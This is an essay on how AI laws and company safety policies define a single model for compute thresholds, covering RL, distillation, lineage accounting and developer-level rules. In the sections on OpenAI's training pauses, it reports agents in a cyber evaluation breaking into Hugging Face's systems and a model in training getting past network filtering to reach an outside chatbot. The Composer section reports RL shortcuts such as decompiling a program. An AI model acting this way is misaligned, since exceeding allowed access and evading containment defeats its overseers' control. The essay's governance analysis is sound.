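Training a model to reason can help it recall knowledge it already has. Li and colleagues tested this with the versions of their models that had trained only on mathematics. When asked directly, Qwen gave 72 percent of the relevant science facts correctly, and its mathematics-trained version gave 73 percent. But the trained version brought up more useful facts while working on a problem. The original Qwen scored 63.7 percent on a broad test of academic subjects when given those facts, and 59.0 percent when given the facts from its own reasoning.

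*Thinking to Recall* (2026) also reports that reasoning helps models with simple factual questions mostly by improving recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking before answering consistently improved recall of stored facts in models trained to do it, while prompting other models to think had mixed results. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, because the models also differed in size and training data.

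Researchers have also improved recall directly with RL. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding the smaller gpt-oss model for correct answers to trivia questions. The paper's measure of recall rose by 9.9 points on the trivia test that supplied the training questions, by 4.2 on a different set of questions, and by only 0.6 on SimpleQA, another test of factual knowledge.

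It is therefore better to divide knowledge into what the weights store and how much of that the model can recall. Pretraining supplies most of the stored knowledge, but later training can improve recall, so a knowledge test on a base model may understate what the finished model can use. RL can't improve recall of a fact that the weights don't store, although the model might infer it from other facts.

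Skill can also depend on knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what a healthy cell culture looks like can't troubleshoot a failing one, however well they reason. Similarly, a model that lacks knowledge may gain less skill from RL, which needs some successful attempts to reward. In the invented example, RL might raise the filtered model's skill only to 0.2 instead of 0.6, so it would succeed 2 percent of the time rather than 6.

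This dependence would make filtering more effective than the simple product suggests, while access to search makes it less effective.

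## What do laws and company safety policies count as one model?

Laws mostly treat a pretraining run and all the developer's later training of the resulting weights as one model. Whether they regulate that model depends on the total computation used to train it. Company policies depend more on what a model can do and who has access to it. In 2026 OpenAI also began setting safety conditions for individual RL runs, several of which can go into a single model.

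### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and places stricter duties on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the stricter category if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk even though it exceeds this threshold. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the category, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

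The cumulative figure includes the computation used for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble. A developer that uses one model to write practice problems for another therefore has to count the computation used to write them. The recital doesn't mention the computation used to train the model that writes the problems, which may be far larger. It doesn't mention RL either, but RL is plainly meant to improve the model, so the computation used for practice attempts should count along with the computation used to update the weights.

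The Commission explained how it interprets these definitions in guidelines published on 18 July 2025 and announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for treating a model as general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, images or video. The Commission's working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Olmo 3 32B, at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, is above the general-purpose threshold but below the one for systemic risk.

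#### Where one model ends and another begins

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice* quotes a passage in which the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run. Earlier small experimental runs are not part of the lifecycle. Any further training by the same developer belongs to the same model, even after release. By this definition, the Olmo 3 base model, the Think version and Olmo 3.1, which had three more weeks of RL, are one model.

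The recital is harder to apply to Olmo 3.1 because the recital refers only to computation before deployment, and the extra RL came after the first release. Solar Open 2 is also hard to classify because it began with the weights of Solar Open 1. Whether it is a new model depends on whether its own pretraining counts as a "large pretraining run".

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but it generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original used,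 the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission expects few current modifications to use that much. For example, mid-training and context extension for the largest K2 model took about an eighth as many tokens as pretraining. If an outside company had done that work on the pretrained weights, the work would have fallen well short of the one-third threshold. When the K2 Team does it, the compute counts toward the same model's total. An outsider's short RL run could still create a new model, but only if the Commission found that it had changed the original significantly despite using so little compute.

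### California and New York

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in American law comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report on models above that threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications. A model that finishes pretraining at 8 × 10²⁵ operations therefore becomes a frontier model if later stages add more than 2 × 10²⁵.

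The statute describes the later work as whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a developer that builds a new release on old weights apparently has to include the run that produced those weights. The clause doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. A developer could argue that generating training data is neither a training run nor a modification, so California's count is less clear than the EU's on this point.

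SB 53 applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), so a developer can fall under the law before training ends. The developer must also have used, or intend to use, enough of its own compute to pass the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't meet this condition. The EU sets its threshold for modifiers as a fraction of the original model's compute, while California uses a fixed amount.

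Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or tie it to a quantity of compute. A short RL run that greatly improved a model's cyber skills could therefore count as a substantial modification, but the developer initially decides whether it does.

Changing which developers the law covers takes new legislation. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report in which the California Department of Technology recommends changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

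#### New York's dropped distillation clause

Under New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, a model could qualify by using more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. As A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, a model distilled from one that met those conditions originally also qualified if its own compute cost was above $5 million.

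Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The Act now covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A student model now qualifies only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how much compute was used to train its teacher.

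Even the original clause would have covered only distillation from larger models into smaller ones, as with the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V4's final model learned from specialist models of its own size, so that stage of its training wouldn't have met the definition.

Both states also limit the heaviest duties to large companies. The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended Act, like SB 53, instead counts a company as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers of two identical models can therefore have different duties because their revenues differ.

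### What triggers a new assessment at a company

The first company policies mostly scheduled tests by multiples of "effective compute", which is raw computation adjusted for better training methods. A method that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles a model's effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling during a training run. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

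Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it could not precisely measure what those improvements added. All three companies have since revised their policies.

OpenAI's later framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), bases its requirements on a model's capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach one of these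 levels, including distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. It doesn't cover persuasion, which OpenAI handles through its usage rules and misuse investigations, and it lists long-range autonomy only as a subject for research.

Because these levels are defined by what a model can do, the training stage that produced an ability doesn't affect the model's level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra, announced that summer, was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

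OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal definitions, covering frontier models under SB 53 and models with systemic risk under the EU Act. It applies to released models and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do, so one model under the law can need several assessments.

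A change in access can trigger a review too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. The model has to pass a safety review before each move to wider access. This addresses dangerous checkpoints that staff can use before release, although the research stage includes every kind of training.

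#### A limit based on prediction

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed another kind of threshold for the whole industry. Companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

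Perplexity is close to the quantity that pretraining minimises, so it tracks that stage well. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values from different labs are hard to compare. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Under this proposal, the other evaluations would have to detect most of what RL adds.

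### OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting particular kinds of training and use. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it said it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said it had also kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

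OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. One model name can therefore cover several RL runs, and OpenAI can allow one while delaying another.

OpenAI's monitoring rules also depend on both a model's capability and what it is doing. They apply to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had previously concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs because these give capable models access to tools, sensitive systems and networks, which pretraining on a fixed corpus does not.

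A second pause followed in September, after a model in training got past weak network filtering on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task didn't allow. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use on 1 October after 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed a different stage, putting off pretraining of its new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident.

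### A safety case for each run

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

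The requirement applies to each decision to start or continue a run, so passing the review once doesn't clear later training. The safety case has to cover the training methods meant to prevent misbehaviour, the isolation of the model, and live monitoring. Several senior managers review it, and each can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

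One provision of the guidelines, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, covers how a model is used after its training run. If the model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to find everything they later used it for, such as generating data or grading other models' answers, and undo the effects. To do this, a company would have to keep records of at least part of its models' training lineage. None of the laws described here attaches a similar condition to its definition of a model.

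OpenAI was still putting its own guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover only RL, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A developer could therefore add agent skills during mid-training, as the daVinci-Dev team did, and not need a safety case until RL began.

| Rule | Unit | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
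| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | A large pretraining run plus the same developer's later training; presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | All training meant to improve capabilities, including synthetic data generation |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations, counted cumulatively | Original run, fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as in California, with no separate rule for distilled models | The same as in California |
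| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model or update that could reach a capability level | Before deployment at High; also during development at Critical |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Models covered by the California and EU definitions | External deployment and some internal use, with new reports after significant post-training |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | A model about to receive wider access | Research, internal deployment and external deployment |
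| OpenAI's training safety cases | A single frontier RL run | RL only |

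## Is a single training run still the right unit to track?

Tracking single training runs is still useful as an early warning, but it is no longer enough on its own. Developers know the size of a pretraining run before it starts, which makes it easy to regulate. But later stages can now use more compute than pretraining, and a different company may carry them out. Counting the compute from every run behind a model solves part of this problem, but it requires records that companies often don't share. Compute also doesn't measure what a model can do, however it is counted.

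### The case for counting pretraining

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators need a first filter they can apply early, and that training compute can serve as one. A developer can calculate the compute of a large pretraining run in advance from the planned model and dataset, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the data or code. Developers can't easily avoid the filter by using less compute, because with the same methods that gives a weaker model. The burden falls mostly on companies that can afford it, since a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million at the prices the paper assumes.

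Heim and Koessler leave out post-training for three reasons. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and how well a model predicts text, are based on pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so remeasuring every version would be a heavy burden.

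They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would allow for this when setting the threshold and testing models, without counting post-training itself. But a regulator worried about models at the 10²⁶ level would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴ to allow for a 20-fold gain, which would cover many more developers.

Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only to select models for scrutiny, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. They also warned that pretraining might become less important, though they expected any such change to be gradual.

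### How compute now divides between stages

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a 2025 essay Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Around September 2024, developers began using RL to train models to reason at length, and the compute for this training grew about tenfold every three to five months. At tenfold every four months, RL that starts with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it in eight months, so growth that fast couldn't last long.

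*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training had reached 10 to 20 percent of total compute. The newest public figures are much higher. The coding company Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model was used after the base model was trained. But Cursor started with another company's weights, so its figure may not be typical, and the leading closed developers don't publish comparable figures.

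A small share of training compute can have a large effect on a model's capabilities. According to the 2025 essay, the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 used GPT-4o as its base, and some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.

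GPT-5 is a harder case for pretraining thresholds. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. If so, a threshold set between the two models' pretraining compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which was better at coding and search. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. This is unconfirmed, but if it is true, counting only the pretraining run would give all these models the same figure.

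In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the problem to get worse if pretraining hits a limit. The world may contain about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and leading models have already been trained on about 15 trillion. If no company could get much further by scaling pretraining, more companies could reach the same level and compete through other methods. Regulators would then have to watch more developers and would find it harder to tell which ones mattered. Caputo wants them to require more transparency and to monitor data, algorithmic advances and inference compute (the compute a model uses when it answers).

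It isn't clear that such a limit is close. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would run out of post-training gains that need little compute. Compute may therefore still separate one generation of models from the next, even if it is a poor way to rank models from the same year.

### Composer 2 and the companies behind it

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. After users soon spotted references to Kimi, a family of open models from Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Cursor continued pretraining it mostly on code, extended its context to 256,000 tokens, ran a short SFT stage, and then used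 large-scale RL on programming tasks.

Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosted RL platform of a third company, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor reports that its own training accounted for 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint. If both figures use the same method, Cursor's own training used about 3 times as much compute as the base model for Composer 2, and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. But Cursor had a reason to emphasise its own contribution, and outsiders can't easily check the figures.

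Cursor's RL seems to have made the model more capable as well as more reliable. During RL, Composer 2 improved both its average score and its best result from several attempts, which the team interprets as a sign that it could solve more problems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes shortcuts that the newer model found during RL. It worked out the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted piece of code in one case, and decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface in another. Attackers use similar techniques to study software. A rule that tracked only Moonshot's pretraining run would not cover the RL stage, where this behaviour appeared.

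Composer's training also has no clear end. Cursor uses RL on real users' sessions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. At three a day, that would be more than a thousand versions a year, far too many to give each a full safety assessment.

### Counting the whole lineage

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that a developer should count everything it spends on the way to a finished system, including training a teacher model, generating data, abandoned branches and work repeated after a crash. Otherwise, a developer can hide most of its spending in a teacher model. For example, the paper says that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from R1, but that the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's training.

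They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rule doesn't discourage it. They would also exempt existing open models, because their records are often poor and anyone can use the models anyway. To stop developers from exploiting this exemption, regulators could still make them count models they had openly released themselves in the previous six months or so.

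Under this proposal, Cursor might not have to count Moonshot's pretraining. Casper and colleagues treat companies as one developer if they formally collaborate on a model, but permission to use an existing model may not count as formal collaboration. The next Composer model could be simpler to classify, because Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI.

The exemption makes sense if open models add no new risk by themselves. It works less well if a hazard requires knowledge from one company's pretraining and skill from another's RL. A stricter lineage count would include every base model, every teacher, and the teachers' teachers. But a developer may not know which models its teachers learned from, as the disputes over distillation show. Models also increasingly train on text from other models, so if the count went back far enough, almost every new model could exceed a fixed threshold.

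### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these accounting problems by regulating the company. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether a crashed run counts twice.

Regulating the company would also cover risks that don't come from a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but they could be dangerous together. The company might also give staff access to a dangerous checkpoint that it never plans to release, or fail to protect a secret training method.

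Spending data support the idea that the final run is a small part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the shares at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

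A $1 billion trigger could easily miss capable developers. According to the same data, MiniMax spent about $141 million on R&D compute in a year, and Z.ai spent about $216 million. Each would have needed roughly $800 million or more in other research costs to qualify, yet Z.ai makes GLM-5, the open model for software engineering described earlier. A lower trigger would cover more such companies but add to the burden on small ones.

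### A worked count

Suppose firm A pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Firm B takes the weights and adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of mid-training and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. Firm B then uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small student model from random weights on the finished model's outputs.

The table shows what each way of counting gives, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold of 10²⁶ is therefore 10.

| What one counts | A's base model | B's finished model | B's student |
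|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| The maker's own compute for that model | 6 | 7 | 0.5 |
| The whole lineage | 6 | 13 (over) | 13.5 (over) |
| The lineage, if A's model is open and exempt | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| All of the developer's final runs | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| All of the developer's R&D compute | 27–63 (over) | 33–78 (over) | 33–78 (over) |

The table counts the student's only run as its pretraining run and excludes the compute used to generate its training data. Counting B's mid-training as pretraining would raise the finished model's figure in the first row to 9, still below the threshold.

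The last row assumes that final runs make up between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of R&D compute, the range Denain and Wu found for spending. Experiments usually get fewer operations per dollar than final runs, but even if they got half as many, A's total would be at least 16.

If B's RL adds a dangerous cyber skill, only the full lineage count and the R&D count cover both B's finished model and the student. The R&D count also covers A's base model and every harmless model either company makes. Exempting A's open model changes B's result completely, although B's model has the same weights and abilities either way.

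A dollar threshold for developers could give another answer. At Heim and Koessler's compute price, B's final runs cost about $53 million and all its R&D compute costs between $230 million and $550 million, so B would probably fall below the $1 billion threshold. But RL gets fewer operations per dollar than pretraining, so B's costs could be much higher.

The student would cost only about $3.5 million at the same price. Even the distillation clause that New York dropped would not have covered it, because that clause applied only above $5 million.

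### Splitting the work

If B handed the RL to a third firm, the two firms' own compute would be 3 and 4 in the table's units, but the compute across the finished model's lineage would still total 13. Counting the lineage is therefore the best protection against splitting work between companies, as long as regulators can find out who did what. The public learned about Composer 2's base model partly because users noticed traces of it.

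Developers could also spread one run across many smaller clusters, which is called distributed training. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay safe. Distributed training could undermine the first condition. Regulators could respond by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but lower limits would mean monitoring more people.

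Distillation threatens the second condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers can use distillation or reuse existing models to get similar abilities while staying below a threshold. The paper also says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute. That may still be true of most fine-tuning, but Cursor's figures show it can't be assumed for every company that builds on another's model.

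### Tracking the system or its abilities

Web search, coding tools and more time to think can also make a model more capable without further training. Regulators could therefore assess the complete system rather than the model alone, which would come closest to measuring what a user can do. Caputo notes that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI apply to "models", while systems and agents are becoming more important sources of risk.

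The difficulty is that developers finish the system last, and anyone with open weights can build a different one. Results also go out of date. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, so an attack that needs too much inference compute today could soon be practical.

Regulators could instead track measured capabilities, as OpenAI's framework does, regardless of which training stage produced them. This is the most direct approach, and the only one that could let regulators distinguish GPT-4o's more persuasive version from its earlier one without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

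Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if only dangerous results bring a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. Capabilities are also hardest to measure while a model is training. Both are good reasons not to rely on capability tests alone. But if developers are already required to test because of their compute or spending, they can't avoid regulation by not looking, although they could still test badly.

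### Comparing the units

| Unit | Does it catch the stage that adds the hazard? | Can regulators measure it before the hazard exists? | Is it hard to evade by splitting work? | What does it cost harmless developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Only if pretraining adds it | Yes | No | Little, if the threshold is high |
| Maker's own compute | Often, if one firm does everything | Mostly, though RL plans can change | No | Little, if the threshold is high |
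| Full lineage | Yes, for all training stages | Partly, if other firms share records | Yes, if nobody hides a source | A lot for small fine-tuners, unless exempt |
| Developer | Yes, if the company is large enough | Yes, from its budget | Partly, if partners count together | Little for small firms, more for large ones |
| Deployed system | Yes, including the effect of tools | No | Mostly | Testing for many businesses |
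| Measured capability | Yes, if the test brings it out | No | Mostly | The cost of testing |

No unit does well on both of the first two tests for every kind of hazard. Regulators can measure compute and budgets early, but they can't tell from them what a model can do. Capability tests can show this only once the ability exists. A better system would require notice based on a planned run or a company's budget, use lineage to decide which models need testing, and use the test results to decide on safeguards. Company-wide rules would cover security and unreleased checkpoints.

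A lineage rule would also need a minimum for new training. Without one, a hobbyist who fine-tuned B's model with 10²⁰ FLOP would inherit a count of 1.3 × 10²⁶ and the same duties as B. A minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP would exempt the hobbyist and still cover B's student.

But even that minimum is far too high to catch some hazards. Restoring the missing virus knowledge in Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took at least 40,000 times less compute. A threshold low enough to catch such training would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary fine-tuning, so regulators would have to control access to the data or test models for the ability instead.
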